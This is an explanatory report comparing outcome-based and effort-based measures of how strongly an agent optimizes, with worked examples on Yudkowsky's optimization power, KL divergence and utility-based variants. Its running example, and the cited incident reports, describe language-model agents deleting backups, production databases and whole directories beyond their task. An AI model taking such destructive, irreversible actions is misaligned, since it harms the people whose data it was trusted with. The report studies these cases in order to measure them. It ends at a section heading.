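# Measuring how strongly an agent optimizes: by the improbability of its outcomes or by the effort it spends

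## Two ways to say how strongly an agent optimizes

Researchers who study artificial agents use "optimization" to mean steering the world toward states that rank high by some standard of preference. For example, a chess program steers a game toward a win, and routing software steers vans toward short routes. There are two broad ways to measure how strongly an agent optimizes. An outcome measure is based on how improbable a result at least as good as the agent's would have been without the agent. An effort measure counts what the agent used to reach its result, such as computation, samples, search steps or pages of written reasoning.

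Suppose a company's shared disk is nearly full, and an employee asks a language-model agent, which can read and change files and run commands, to free some space. The agent does the job twice from the same starting state. In one run, it deletes a folder of backups with a single command, freeing 400 gigabytes within seconds. In the other, it works for an hour. It lists directories, compares files to tell true duplicates from files that only share a name, deletes the spare copies, and frees 40 gigabytes.

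If we measure effort, the agent optimized hundreds of times harder in the run where it spent an hour sorting. But it optimized harder in the run where it deleted the folder if we measure outcomes and assume that it prefers more free space. The answers differ because effort and outcomes are different things to measure.

The company would much rather have had the second run, but an outcome measure scores a result only by the agent's own preferences. If the agent had ranked every disk without backups below every disk with them, the deletion would have ranked near the bottom and scored close to zero.

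The careless command is realistic. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 207 described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, and 39% of them involved deletion, including of whole drives and home directories. One agent, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all of a project's code. People write such reports when something has gone wrong, so the percentages don't measure how often agents do this.

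The OECD's incident monitor entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a coding agent misread a routine task and wiped out the working data of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The outage lasted 30 hours. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that, according to the company's founder, the whole deletion took a single call to the hosting provider. This was a very large effect for very little effort, but it is a weaker example of strong optimization in the outcome sense, because nothing in these accounts suggests that an empty database ranked high by any preference the agent was pursuing.

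### Agents, runs and results

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions based on what it observes. The agent in the scenario is a language model with tools. In Zhong and colleagues' description, the model writes a structured request (a tool call), a surrounding program called the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model then writes the next request. A session can include hundreds of these rounds.

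The *trajectory* is the whole sequence of actions and observations in one run. The deletion's trajectory is one command and the disk's reply, while the sorting's is an hour of commands and replies. The *outcome* is the resulting state of the world, here how much free space the disk has and which files are still on it. An effort measure depends only on the trajectory, while an outcome measure depends on the outcome and what it is compared with. If the agent had removed the same 40 gigabytes of duplicates with one lucky command, its outcome score would therefore be the same.

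Measuring effort also requires deciding what to count. *Difficulty of the Difficulty*, a chapter from a textbook on optimization, starts with the processor time a program uses, then points out that this varies with the computer, the operating system and the programming language. For the disk agent, one could count commands, minutes, dollars or tokens (the fragments of words a language model reads and writes). These counts need not rise together, since a single command can keep a machine busy all night.

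A *policy* gives the probability that an agent takes each available action in every situation. If an agent deletes the backup folder in one run out of ten and sorts duplicates in the other nine, its policy has probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 for those actions in that situation. A language model is a policy over text because it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and technical papers often call the model itself the policy. The *base model* is the language model before the optimization in question. If the company further trains a general-purpose model to clean up disks, the general-purpose model is the base model.

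### Preferences, probabilities and bits

A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes from worse to better without measuring how much better one is than another. For the disk agent, freeing 400 gigabytes is better than freeing 40, and freeing 40 is better than freeing none. This ranking is enough to choose between guaranteed outcomes, but not to choose between a sure 40 gigabytes and a plan with one chance in five of freeing 400 and otherwise nothing.

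A *utility function* settles the choice by giving each outcome a number. If utility is the number of gigabytes freed, the gamble is worth 80 on average and beats the sure 40. If the disk needs only about 40 gigabytes to keep working, the numbers might instead be 10 for freeing 400, 9 for freeing 40 and 0 for freeing none. The gamble is then worth 2 on average, and freeing 40 for certain is worth 9. Both functions rank the three outcomes in the same order.

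A *probability distribution* assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the company has logged how much space employees free by tidying in an ordinary hour, with no agent at work. They free less than 40 gigabytes in seven hours out of eight, at least 40 but less than 400 in a little under one hour in eight, and 400 or more in one hour out of 1,024.

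Probabilities this small are awkward to compare, so researchers measure them in *bits*, where each bit is one halving of probability. A one-in-two result is worth one bit, a one-in-four result two bits, and a one-in-1,024 result ten. Stuart Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) gives 19.9 bits for a one-in-a-million result. In the disk example, freeing at least 40 gigabytes has a probability of one in eight, so it is worth three bits, and freeing at least 400 gigabytes is worth ten. The seven-bit difference comes from how much less often the company's disk gains 400 gigabytes than 40 on its own, not from the deletion freeing ten times as much space.

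In this report, *outcome extremity* means the improbability of a result at least as good as the actual one, judged by the agent's own preferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) gives the usual formula for it, which counts how many times 1 must be halved to reach the probability of such a result. *Optimization power* here refers only to that formula.

The three bits and the ten both depend on a comparison with an ordinary hour. The *baseline* is whatever we compare an agent's result with. Here it is a probability distribution, which *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) calls the default distribution and interprets either as what we would expect if the agent did not act or as what would follow from some default action. A baseline can also be a single state, such as the disk as it would have been if nobody had run the agent, or another policy. *Some Problems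 with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) uses a reference agent as the baseline, possibly one that always does nothing.

The choice of baseline can change the answer completely. If the baseline is a script that always deletes the largest folder, which here holds the backups, freeing 400 gigabytes is certain and counts as zero bits of optimization. A later section discusses how to choose a baseline, which is the main difficulty with the outcome approach.

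### How far one policy lies from another

*KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of an event's probability under the first distribution to its probability under the second, with each event weighted by its probability under the first.

Say the base model deletes the backup folder in 1% of runs, and the version trained to clean disks does so in 10%. Deletion is then ten times as likely as before, and the base-two logarithm of ten is 3.32. Leaving the folder alone has become slightly less likely, 90% against 99%, and the logarithm of that ratio is −0.138. Weighting each by how often the trained version does it gives

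0.10 × 3.32 + 0.90 × (−0.138) ≈ 0.21 bits.

This is the average extra surprise per run for an observer who expects the base model when the trained version is running. If the observer expects the trained version but the base model is running, the same calculation gives only 0.10 bits. *Six and a half intuitions for KL divergence* uses this same pair of distributions to explain the asymmetry. An observer who gives an event a 1% chance but sees it one time in ten is very surprised fairly often, while one who gives it a 10% chance but sees it one time in a hundred is never that surprised.

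When the distributions are over an agent's actions and one of them belongs to a reference policy, the result is the agent's *behavioural divergence*. It measures neither outcomes nor effort, so the 0.21 bits would be the same whether the backup folder held 4 gigabytes or 4,000, and whether sorting duplicates took a minute or a week. Because it is also measured in bits, a reader told only that some procedure applied "three bits of optimization" can't tell whether that refers to a rare result or a changed policy.

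### "Process-based" has another meaning

Effort measures are process-based because they depend on the process and not on the result. In machine learning, "process-based" usually describes a way of training. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes outcome-based approaches, which supervise a model's final answer, from process-based ones, which supervise the reasoning that leads to it. If the third step of a five-step solution contains an error, outcome-based feedback marks the answer wrong without showing where the error is. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares process-based feedback to a teacher pointing to line 3.

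That kind of supervision grades steps, whereas an effort measure only counts them, so a wrong step adds as much as a right one. The two can even conflict. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) notes that feedback on individual steps can lead to overly long chains of reasoning, which take more effort. From here on, "process-based" refers to counting effort, not to the training method.

### Why the choice matters

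Suppose the company wants to limit how hard its agent optimizes. A rule that stops the agent after ten commands would end the hour of sorting almost immediately but allow the deletion. A rule against results worth more than five bits would allow the sorting and block the deletion, but only if someone could calculate the bits before the command ran. That is hard to do, which helps explain why the controls on sale today limit effort.

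Anthropic's models, for instance, have an effort setting with up to five levels. Anthropic's *Effort*, the documentation for developers, says that the setting affects every token the model writes, including tool calls, but calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget"; a separate parameter sets the hard limit. Besides thinking time, the setting influences how many files the model reads and how much it verifies, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*. At the lowest level, the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or check in long agent prompts. In the disk scenario, a check is what protects the backup folder from the agent, so turning effort down might make the more extreme outcome more likely.

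Comparing agents raises the same problem. Anthropic tells developers that Claude Fable 5 at lower effort often outperforms earlier models at the second-highest level, so equal effort does not mean equal results. One could try to combine the two quantities, and readers of Armstrong's post argued over whether the outcome measure already does so. Some objected that it ignores resources, so a program that blindly tries every possibility gets the highest score. Others replied that it already reflects resource limits, because an agent that runs out of time achieves nothing and scores nothing. That reply works for a particular agent on particular hardware with a deadline, but it doesn't help to compare two agents that reach the same result before the deadline when one uses a thousand times the resources.

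The alternative is to keep both quantities and plot one against the other. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, treats an agent's score as a function of its expenditure in money, tokens or time. One can then compare agents' scores at a fixed expenditure, such as how much space each frees for ten dollars, or their expenditures at a fixed score, such as how much each spends to free 40 gigabytes. The two comparisons can rank agents differently, because an agent that reaches easy targets with little expenditure may never reach a hard one, however much it spends.

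A companion piece, METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (2026), uses such curves to measure what it calls optimization ability: the budget at which an agent and a human, each spending that amount, make the same improvement. The test case was a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where a further 1% of speed costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Across six expensive runs, the horizons were between zero and $3,000. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to as well, but METR re-ran their final programs and found no improvement over the starting point. Their apparent gains came from random variation in the timings, but a measure of effort alone would still count all the money they spent as optimization.

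## Measuring an outcome in bits

Yudkowsky's formula needs two inputs, the agent's preference ordering and a baseline that gives a probability for every outcome. Rank the outcomes from worst to best. Find the one that happened, and add up the baseline probabilities of that outcome and of every other outcome the agent likes at least as much. The score is minus the base-two logarithm of the total:

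optimization power of x = −log₂ (sum of p(y) over every outcome y at least as good as x)

Here x is the outcome that happened and p(y) is the baseline probability of outcome y.

When there are finitely many outcomes, *Measuring Optimization Power* counts those at least as good as the one achieved and divides by the total number, which treats all outcomes as equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses the default distribution even then, so two bits always means that the default probability of doing at least this well was one in four.

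Suppose there are eight equally likely states, and the agent prefers them in a strict order.

| State reached | States at least as good | Baseline probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| Second best | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Third best | 3 | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| Fourth best | 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Fifth best | 5 | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| Sixth best | 6 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| Seventh best | 7 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| Worst | 8 | 1 | 0 |

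Moving from the second-best state to the best adds a full bit, while moving from the worst to the seventh best adds only 0.19 bits. These gaps depend only on the probabilities, so an agent that barely prefers the best state to the second best still scores a full bit more for reaching it. Utility-based versions of the measure try to change this.

The same steps apply if the states aren't equally likely. Suppose the best state has a baseline probability of 1/64 and the second best has 15/64. The second best is still worth two bits, because the two together have a probability of one in four, but the best is now worth six bits.

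An agent's score also can't exceed that of the best possible outcome. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not come up heads on its next flip. This AI can score only about one bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and builds enormous machinery to check that the coin is gone.

### The score as surprise

Yudkowsky also describes the score as how surprised someone would be by the outcome if they believed no optimizer was present. Statisticians use the same quantity to interpret tests. A p-value is the probability of a test result at least as extreme as the observed one if the hypothesis and the test's other assumptions are true. The S-value is minus the base-two logarithm of the p-value. In *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*, Rafi and Greenland (2020) explain that a result with an S-value of ten bits is as surprising as ten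 heads in a row from a fair coin.

On that scale, the disk agent's deletion of the backup folder is as surprising as ten heads in a row, and its hour of sorting is as surprising as three. *On the Ambiguities of Incompatibility in Frequentist Inference* (2025) cautions that this is only a comparison with something familiar. No universal scale determines whether a given number of bits is a lot of surprise or a little.

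The bits are calculated as if no optimizer were present, which confused some readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. One of them worried that if you knew everything about the world, nothing would surprise you, and so nothing would count as an optimizer. The reply used the example of a room-tidying robot. Suppose the owner thinks that without the robot, the room would have only a 1/2,048 chance of being tidy. If the robot tidies it, the robot scores 11 bits. The score depends on what would have happened without the robot, so the owner can be certain that the robot works and still give it 11 bits. An owner who becomes even surer that the room would have stayed untidy should give the robot a higher score.

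A later reply suggested that anyone who dislikes imaginary alternatives could run a controlled experiment by setting up the messy room twice, once with the robot and once without. This gives the score a concrete meaning, but it works poorly for high scores. The owner would need about 2,000 trials without the robot to expect a single tidy room, and about a billion for a 30-bit result. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate exact scores for most real problems and offers the measure as a standard to reason with.

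### What a high score is evidence for

According to Yudkowsky, the score "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", so a highly optimized outcome is strong evidence that an optimizer produced it. A commenter objected that this repeats a well-known mistake about p-values.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of that observation under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Optimization power instead uses the probability of getting the actual outcome *or anything better* without an optimizer, and leaves out how probable the outcome would be with one. In the commenter's example, we know in advance that any optimizer would reach at least 100 bits. A ten-bit result is then evidence against an optimizer, even though the chance of doing at least that well without one was only 1 in 1,024.

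The commenter allowed that the Bayesian reading might work if an optimizer is as likely to reach one number of bits as any other. Suppose an optimizer's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 200 bits, so it has one chance in 200 of landing between 10 and 11. Without an optimizer, if the outcomes are fine-grained enough, the chance of landing there is 1/1,024 − 1/2,048, or one in 2,048. The result therefore favours an optimizer by about 10 to 1, not 1,024 to 1. Each further bit doubles the ratio, which reaches about 10,000 to 1 at 20 bits. But a result between three and four bits has one chance in 16 without an optimizer and one in 200 with an optimizer, so it counts against an optimizer by about 12 to 1.

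*Technical Issues in the Interpretation of S-values*, a companion paper by Greenland and Rafi (2020), gives a more general limit on how much a p-value can raise the odds against the hypothesis under test. Under certain restrictions on the alternatives, the upper bound is 1/(−e · p · ln p), which is about 54 to 1 for ten bits and 1.4 to 1 for three. So Yudkowsky's conclusion seems right for very high scores, unless we have reason to expect something even more extreme from any optimizer, but wrong for a score like the disk agent's three bits.

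This measure assumes that we knew the agent's preferences before we saw the outcome. Yudkowsky considers someone who flips a coin 30 times and gets a random-looking string. If a mind wanted exactly that string, the result would count as 30 bits of optimization. He answers that the description of the preference must be counted too, and that saying what a mind wants and how powerful it is should make the whole description of events shorter. Specifying an arbitrary string of 30 flips takes about 30 bits, so positing a mind that wanted it doesn't shorten the description.

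When the preferences are unknown, we use some of the evidence to work out what the agent wants and some to work out how powerful it is. Only the rest supports the claim that there is an agent. There must also be no simpler explanation. For example, if a coin always comes up heads, we can just say that it does, without adding that it wants heads.

### Adding scores over independent problems

Suppose an agent works on two unrelated problems and reaches a one-in-four result (two bits) on the first and a one-in-eight result (three bits) on the second. The baseline probability of doing at least this well on both is 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, or five bits. The bits add because probabilities of independent events multiply, so their logarithms add.

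This works if "at least as good" means at least as good on each problem separately. An agent may instead care about the total, and accept a worse result on one problem for a better one on the other. For example, an agent might face two copies of the eight-state problem, value each state at one point more than the next one down, and rank pairs of states by their total points. If it reaches the second-best state in the first problem and the best in the second, three of the 64 possible pairs are at least as good: the pair it got, the reverse pair, and the best state in both. The joint score is log₂(64/3), or about 4.4 bits instead of five.

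Adding the scores also overstates the evidence. Rafi and Greenland called the S-value additive over independent sources in preprints, but corrected this because the combined information from independent tests is less than the sum of their S-values. By their method, a total of five bits from two tests is only as surprising as 2.8 bits from one. Two results can total five bits or more in many ways, and about one pair in seven does so by chance.

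### Running the same solver twice

Because bits add, an agent that repeats the same job can seem to become more powerful. A comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* describes a machine that solves a simplified Rubik's cube with eight equally likely positions. One position is best, one is second best, and the agent is indifferent among the other six. A machine that always reaches the best position scores three bits. If it solves the puzzle again, it scores another three, for a total of six, so it seems twice as powerful just because it ran twice.

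Yudkowsky uses Deep Blue, the chess computer, to explain why people's sense of what is impressive differs from optimization power. Deep Blue's programmers optimized once, when they wrote the program, but the program has to optimize every game separately. Someone who sees an obvious program for producing many solutions won't be more impressed by all the solutions together than by the writing of the program.

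Dividing the total by the number of runs corrects the first machine's score, which is then three bits however often it runs, but an average over a few runs can still depend on luck. Suppose a second machine sometimes stops at the second-best position, and in three runs it scores two, two and three bits, an average of 2.33. If it reaches the best position 90% of the time and the second-best otherwise, its long-run average is 2.9 bits and these three runs were unlucky. About one set of three runs in 37 would have exactly two second-best results.

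The commenter's repair is to separate two quantities. One is the number of bits the machine exerted in a particular run, which is the original formula. The other is the average number of bits we would expect over reruns:

expected score = sum over outcomes x of (probability of x with the agent) × (optimization power of x)

The average weights each outcome's optimization power by the agent's own probabilities, but the baseline used to calculate that power still leaves the agent out. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses the same average to score an action whose outcome is uncertain.

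If a lottery ticket has one chance in 2²⁴ (about 17 million) of winning and the baseline is an ordinary ticket holder, a winner exerted 24 bits in the single-run sense. The winner's expected score is about a millionth of a bit, because almost every rerun ends in a loss. The single-run score describes how unusual the result was, but the expected score is the better guide to what would happen if the same person bought another ticket.

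Many agents cannot be rerun. The commenter imagines finding that a person exerted a trillion bits over a lifetime, when the average over many reruns of that life would have been a million. A software agent is easier to rerun, since its owner can often restore the starting state. The disk agent deletes the backup folder in one run out of ten and sorts duplicates in the rest, so its expected score is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 bits. An agent that always sorts scores 3 bits. A one-in-ten chance of losing the backups raises the average by only 0.7 bits, so someone worried about rare extreme results should look at the individual runs as well as the average.

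Averaging also adds information about preferences that the ordering didn't contain. A ranking alone can't settle a choice between gambles, as the disk example showed. Converting states to bits can, but *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* points out that the bits then act as rewards, and the best agent is whichever collects the most. In the eight-state example, an even chance of the best and fourth-best states averages two bits, the same as getting the second-best state for certain, but the ordering doesn't imply that the agent would be indifferent between them.

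### Why a random pick doesn't score zero

An agent that picks one of the eight states uniformly at random isn't optimizing. Its expected score is the average of the right-hand column of the table:

3 − log₂(8!)/8 ≈ 1.09 bits

The zero point of the scale is the worst state in the preference ordering, rather than a typical result under the baseline. An agent therefore scores zero on average only if it ends up in the worst state every time.

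The offset depends on how finely the preferences divide the outcomes. With two equally likely states, one better than the other, a random pick averages half a bit. With 100 ranked states, it averages 1.40 bits. As the number of states grows, the average approaches 1.44 bits, which Greenland and Rafi give as the average S-value of a valid test when the hypothesis under test is true. Ties lower the average. The puzzle in the previous example has six equally bad positions, so a random scramble averages 0.63 bits.

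The disk example has the same problem. If the agent's preferences distinguish only three results (less than 40 gigabytes, at least 40 but less than 400, and 400 or more), an hour in which employees tidy the disk as usual scores 0.38 bits on average. If every extra byte counts as an improvement, the same hour scores close to 1.44 bits, although the employees did nothing differently.

An extra bit hardly matters for a 100-bit result, but it matters for low scores and even more for sums. An agent that picks at random in 100 separate eight-state problems collects about 109 bits in total, and comparing that total to 109 heads in a row would be badly misleading.

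The statistician I. J. Good dealt with the equivalent problem in the 1950s by subtracting the expected noise from the score. Greenland and Rafi chose not to, because below-average results then get negative values, which are awkward for a measure of information against a hypothesis. Negative values seem less awkward for an agent, where they would mean that it did worse than the baseline does on average. With 1.09 subtracted, the best of the eight states scores 1.91 bits, the fourth best −0.09 and the worst −1.09, and random picks average zero however many problems there are. Comparing two results under the same baseline requires no correction, because the offset cancels, so the deletion is seven bits more extreme than the sorting either way.

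## Giving credit for how much better an outcome is

Optimization power depends only on how the agent ranks outcomes, so the disk agent's deletion scores seven bits higher than its hour of sorting, no matter how slightly the agent prefers 400 gigabytes to 40. In the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*, Armstrong argues that how much better an outcome is matters too, because we need not fear an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better.

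Another of Armstrong's examples uses eight equally likely states with utilities from 0 to 7. The best state scores 3 bits. If its utility rises from 7 to ten trillion, it still scores 3 bits, because it is still one state in eight.

This becomes a serious problem with gambles. An even gamble between the best and fourth-best states ties with the second-best state at 2 bits. If the best state is worth ten trillion and the second-best is worth 6, the gamble is worth about five trillion and should score higher than the second-best state. If the second-best state is instead worth ten trillion minus one, it is worth about twice as much as the gamble, so the gamble should score lower. The bits and probabilities are the same in both cases, so no rule that calculates a gamble's score from them alone can get both right.

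We could instead treat every possible gamble over the eight states as an outcome. Getting the best state for certain would then score infinity, because it is a single point in a continuous space. If we averaged the scores of a gamble's possible results, a gamble that almost always gives the worst state would also score infinity, as long as it had any chance of giving the best.

A more promising repair is to measure how often the default distribution yields at least the gamble's average utility. In Armstrong's first case, only the best state is worth five trillion or more, so the gamble scores 3 bits and correctly beats the second-best state. In the other case, two states are worth that much, so the gamble scores 2 bits and ties with a state worth twice as much. The score changes only when the average passes another state's utility.

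### Counting shares of utility

Utilities are awkward to build into a measure because their zero point and unit are arbitrary. An agent makes the same choices if we double all its utilities or add 100 to each. As *Towards Measures of Optimisation* explains, only ratios of differences in utility are meaningful, so a measure should not change when we change the zero point or unit.

In 2012, Alex Altair, a researcher who works on the theory of optimization, proposed a tentative definition that had this problem. It divided the growth rate of expected utility by its current value, so going from 10 to 20 is a gain of 100%. If we add 90 to every utility, the same improvement goes from 100 to 110, a gain of 10%. *What is optimization power, formally?* called the attempt promising but inconclusive.

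*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring every utility from the worst outcome. It then asks what share of the default's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one:

score of x = −log₂ (A ÷ B)

Here A is the sum of p(y) × (u(y) − u(worst)) over every outcome y at least as good as x, and B is the same sum over all outcomes.

With utilities from 0 to 7, the best state accounts for 7/28 of the total and scores 2 bits. The second best scores 1.1 bits. Doubling or shifting the utilities changes neither score. But if the best state's utility rises to ten trillion, almost all of the default's expected utility comes from its one-in-eight chance of that state, so the share is close to 1 and the score falls from 2 bits to nearly zero. Armstrong objected that the original formula gives no credit for such an improvement, and this formula lowers the score for it.

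Impossible outcomes also affect the score, because they determine how much the utilities count. Suppose we add a ninth state with utility −1,000 and zero probability. The best state's score rises from 2 bits to 2.995. Every real state is now roughly 1,000 above the worst, so the utilities almost cancel and leave the default probability of doing at least this well. The score therefore approaches ordinary optimization power. This contradicts the claim in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* that an addition like this can make the score arbitrarily low. The paper reasons that nearly all the expected utility then comes from avoiding the terrible outcome, which is guaranteed anyway.

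### Turning utility into a code

John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, connects utility to bits through data compression. An efficient code uses short descriptions for likely states and long ones for unlikely states, so a state with probability q takes −log₂ q bits. Wentworth's idea is to invent a distribution in which the states the agent likes are the likely ones. In base two, it is

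q(x) = 2^u(x) ÷ (sum of 2^u(y) over all y)

An agent that maximizes expected utility also minimizes the average number of bits needed to describe the world in this code. For example, a builder who wants a house uses a code in which worlds with houses have short descriptions, so turning a pile of lumber into a house shortens the description.

Suppose the disk agent assigns utility 10 to freeing 400 gigabytes, 9 to freeing 40 and 0 to freeing none. Describing these outcomes takes 0.59, 1.59 and 10.59 bits respectively. Compared with freeing nothing, deletion saves 10 bits and sorting saves 9, the same numbers as their utilities. Doubling the utilities to 20, 18 and 0 would express the same preferences, but the savings would double to 20 and 18 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows that the savings always equal the difference in expected utility, because the average description length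 is a constant minus expected utility.

Wentworth acknowledges that the scale can be chosen freely. The equivalence lets us see a utility maximizer as making the world resemble a particular model. But it doesn't provide a unit for comparing two agents, because these bits are only a relabeling of utility.

### Six requirements that lead back to expected utility

In *Optimisation Measures*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) asked whether any utility-based measure could do better, and listed the properties it should satisfy. Below, p is the default distribution, q and r are distributions over outcomes that the agent's actions might produce, u is the utility function, E_q(u) is the average utility under q, and S(p, q, u) is the score.

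| Requirement | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | S is continuous in p, q and u | Tiny changes don't make the score jump |
| Invariance under positive scaling | S(p, q, αu) = S(p, q, u) for α > 0 | The unit of utility doesn't matter |
| Invariance under translation | S(p, q, u + β) = S(p, q, u) | The zero point doesn't matter |
| Zero for unchanged expected utility | S(p, q, u) = 0 if E_q(u) = E_p(u) | No average gain earns no credit |
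| Strict monotonicity | S(p, q, u) > S(p, r, u) if E_q(u) > E_r(u) | More expected utility always scores higher |
| Convex-linearity | S(p, λq + (1 − λ)r, u) = λS(p, q, u) + (1 − λ)S(p, r, u) for λ from 0 to 1 | A random choice between two actions scores the average of their scores |
| Interesting and not weird | None | The measure isn't brittle and teaches something that expected utility doesn't |

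Optimization power, averaged over an agent's possible outcomes, satisfies convex-linearity and both invariance requirements but fails the other three formal requirements. In one example of a monotonicity failure, three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4. Getting the middle outcome for certain has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An even chance of the worst and best outcomes has a lower expected utility, 2, but scores 0.79 bits.

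The first six requirements together leave very little freedom in choosing the score. Every distribution is a mixture of distributions that each make one outcome certain, so by convex-linearity the score of q is the average under q of f(x), the score of a single outcome x.

Strict monotonicity requires that ranking gambles by average f give the same order as ranking them by average u. Suppose that, according to u, some middling outcome is exactly as good as a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst. Then f must also put it 60% of the way from the worst to the best. The same argument works for every outcome, so f can differ from u only in its zero point and its unit. This is the uniqueness part of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the standard foundation of expected utility.

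The requirement of a zero score for no gain then fixes the zero point, which leaves

S(p, q, u) = c × (E_q(u) − E_p(u))

where c is positive and doesn't depend on what the agent did. The invariance requirements constrain only c, which must halve when the utilities double and stay the same when they shift. For instance, c could be 1 divided by the gap between the best and worst utilities, provided that the agent isn't indifferent among all outcomes.

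With that choice, the disk agent's score depends on how much better 400 gigabytes is than 40. If the utilities are 10, 9 and 0, deletion for certain scores 0.89 and sorting for certain scores 0.79. If they are 400, 40 and 0, the scores are 0.99 and 0.09. But the score now hardly depends on how improbable the outcome is. If employees freed 400 gigabytes in one hour out of a million rather than one in 1,024, deletion would gain ten bits of optimization power, while this score would barely change.

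MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel conclude that a measure with the first six properties probably lacks the seventh. They call this moderately strong evidence rather than a proof, because c may depend on p and u in subtler ways, and someone might find a choice of c that adds something new.

### Credit for the least disturbance

The way out that *Optimisation Measures* presents, suggested by the researcher Scott Garrabrant, is to give up convex-linearity. It starts with a measure of disturbance, meaning how much an action changes the distribution over outcomes, whether or not the agent wanted the change. (Impact penalties, the subject of a later section, also measure disturbance.) The agent gets credit only for the least disturbance that would have produced at least as much expected utility:

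S(p, q, u) = smallest KL divergence of p from r, over every r with E_r(u) ≥ E_q(u)

The average in this KL divergence is taken under p, the default.

Suppose that by default a disk has enough free space half the time, and its file listing is in name order half the time, independently. The agent cares only about space, which has utility 1 if there is enough and 0 otherwise. It raises the chance of enough space to 3/4. Along the way, it also raises the chance of name order to 9/10. The disturbance to the space is

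½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¾) + ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) ≈ 0.21 bits

The same calculation gives 0.74 bits for the file listing, so the total disturbance is about 0.94 bits. But a distribution that left the listing unchanged would have been just as good for the agent, so those 0.74 bits don't count and the agent scores 0.21 bits. An agent that only rearranged the listing would score zero.

When an action lowers expected utility, the score is minus the smallest disturbance needed to bring expected utility back to its default level. An agent that lowered the chance of having enough space to 1/4 would score −0.19 bits.

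This measure gets both of Armstrong's cases right. When only the best state is worth ten trillion, the gamble scores 0.46 bits and the second-best state scores −0.19. The second score is negative because settling for a utility of 6 gives up the default's one-in-eight chance of ten trillion. When the second-best state is worth ten trillion minus one, it scores about 32 bits and the gamble scores only 0.19.

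The drawback is that individual outcomes can no longer be given scores that average to the score of the whole distribution. An even mixture of the default and the agent's 3/4 chance gives a 5/8 chance of enough space. Under convex-linearity, this mixture would get half the agent's score, or 0.10 bits, but it gets 0.05 bits. So someone investigating an accident, for example, can't break the agent's overall score into scores for each run to find out how strongly it optimized in that one.

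The direction of the KL divergence also matters. If the agent guarantees enough space, the score is infinite, because an outcome with probability one half under the default now never happens. Reversing the divergence, so that the average is taken under r, gives 1 bit, which is also the optimization power of a one-in-two outcome. *Optimisation Measures* allows other notions of disturbance, and the reversed divergence seems better suited to agents that reliably succeed.

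### Later measures built on the same mathematics

Work since 2023 has used the reversed version, though not under Garrabrant's name for it. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how well an agent's behaviour fits the hypothesis that it is pursuing a given utility function. For each level of expected utility, they find the most random policy that reaches it. They then pick the one that best predicts the agent's actions, and score how much better it predicts them than uniform guessing does.

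In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and walks toward it 80% of the time, which scores 0.19 in natural-logarithm units, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always walks toward the cheese scores one bit. For a single decision like this, the score equals the smallest divergence from random behaviour that would earn the same expected utility. This is Garrabrant's idea with the divergence reversed and random behaviour as the baseline. The score concerns actions rather than outcomes, so it is closer to behavioural divergence than to outcome extremity.

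MacDermott and colleagues proved that the units of utility don't affect their score. A simpler version that put the utility function directly into a standard formula gave the mouse a higher score for goal-directedness when they doubled the value of the cheese. They also widened the goal in a small grid world from one square to four and scored the best policy for each version. The score fell as the goal got easier, so a utility-based measure can still reflect difficulty. However, a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it. They note that making the score negative for worse-than-random performance would fix this.

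*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) treats optimizing power as an input, k, instead of calculating it from results. Under the paper's definition, an optimizer with k = 0 leaves the starting distribution unchanged. Expected value never falls as k rises, and as k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to outcomes close to the best. In one example, each outcome's probability is proportional to p(x) × e^(k × value), where p(x) is its starting probability. This distribution reaches a given expected value with the least reversed KL divergence from the starting distribution. If two outcomes start out equally likely and have values 0 and 1, the better one's probability is 73% at k = 1 and 99.995% at k = 10.

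In that example, doubling the values has the same effect as doubling k, so the unit of k is arbitrary, like that of Wentworth's bits. The definition also allows an optimizer that jumps straight to the best outcome at any k above zero, so the same k can correspond to very different amounts of optimization in two optimizers. So k can't serve as a common scale, though this doesn't affect the results of Cross and colleagues, which concern what happens as k goes to infinity.

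### Whether utilities belong in the measure

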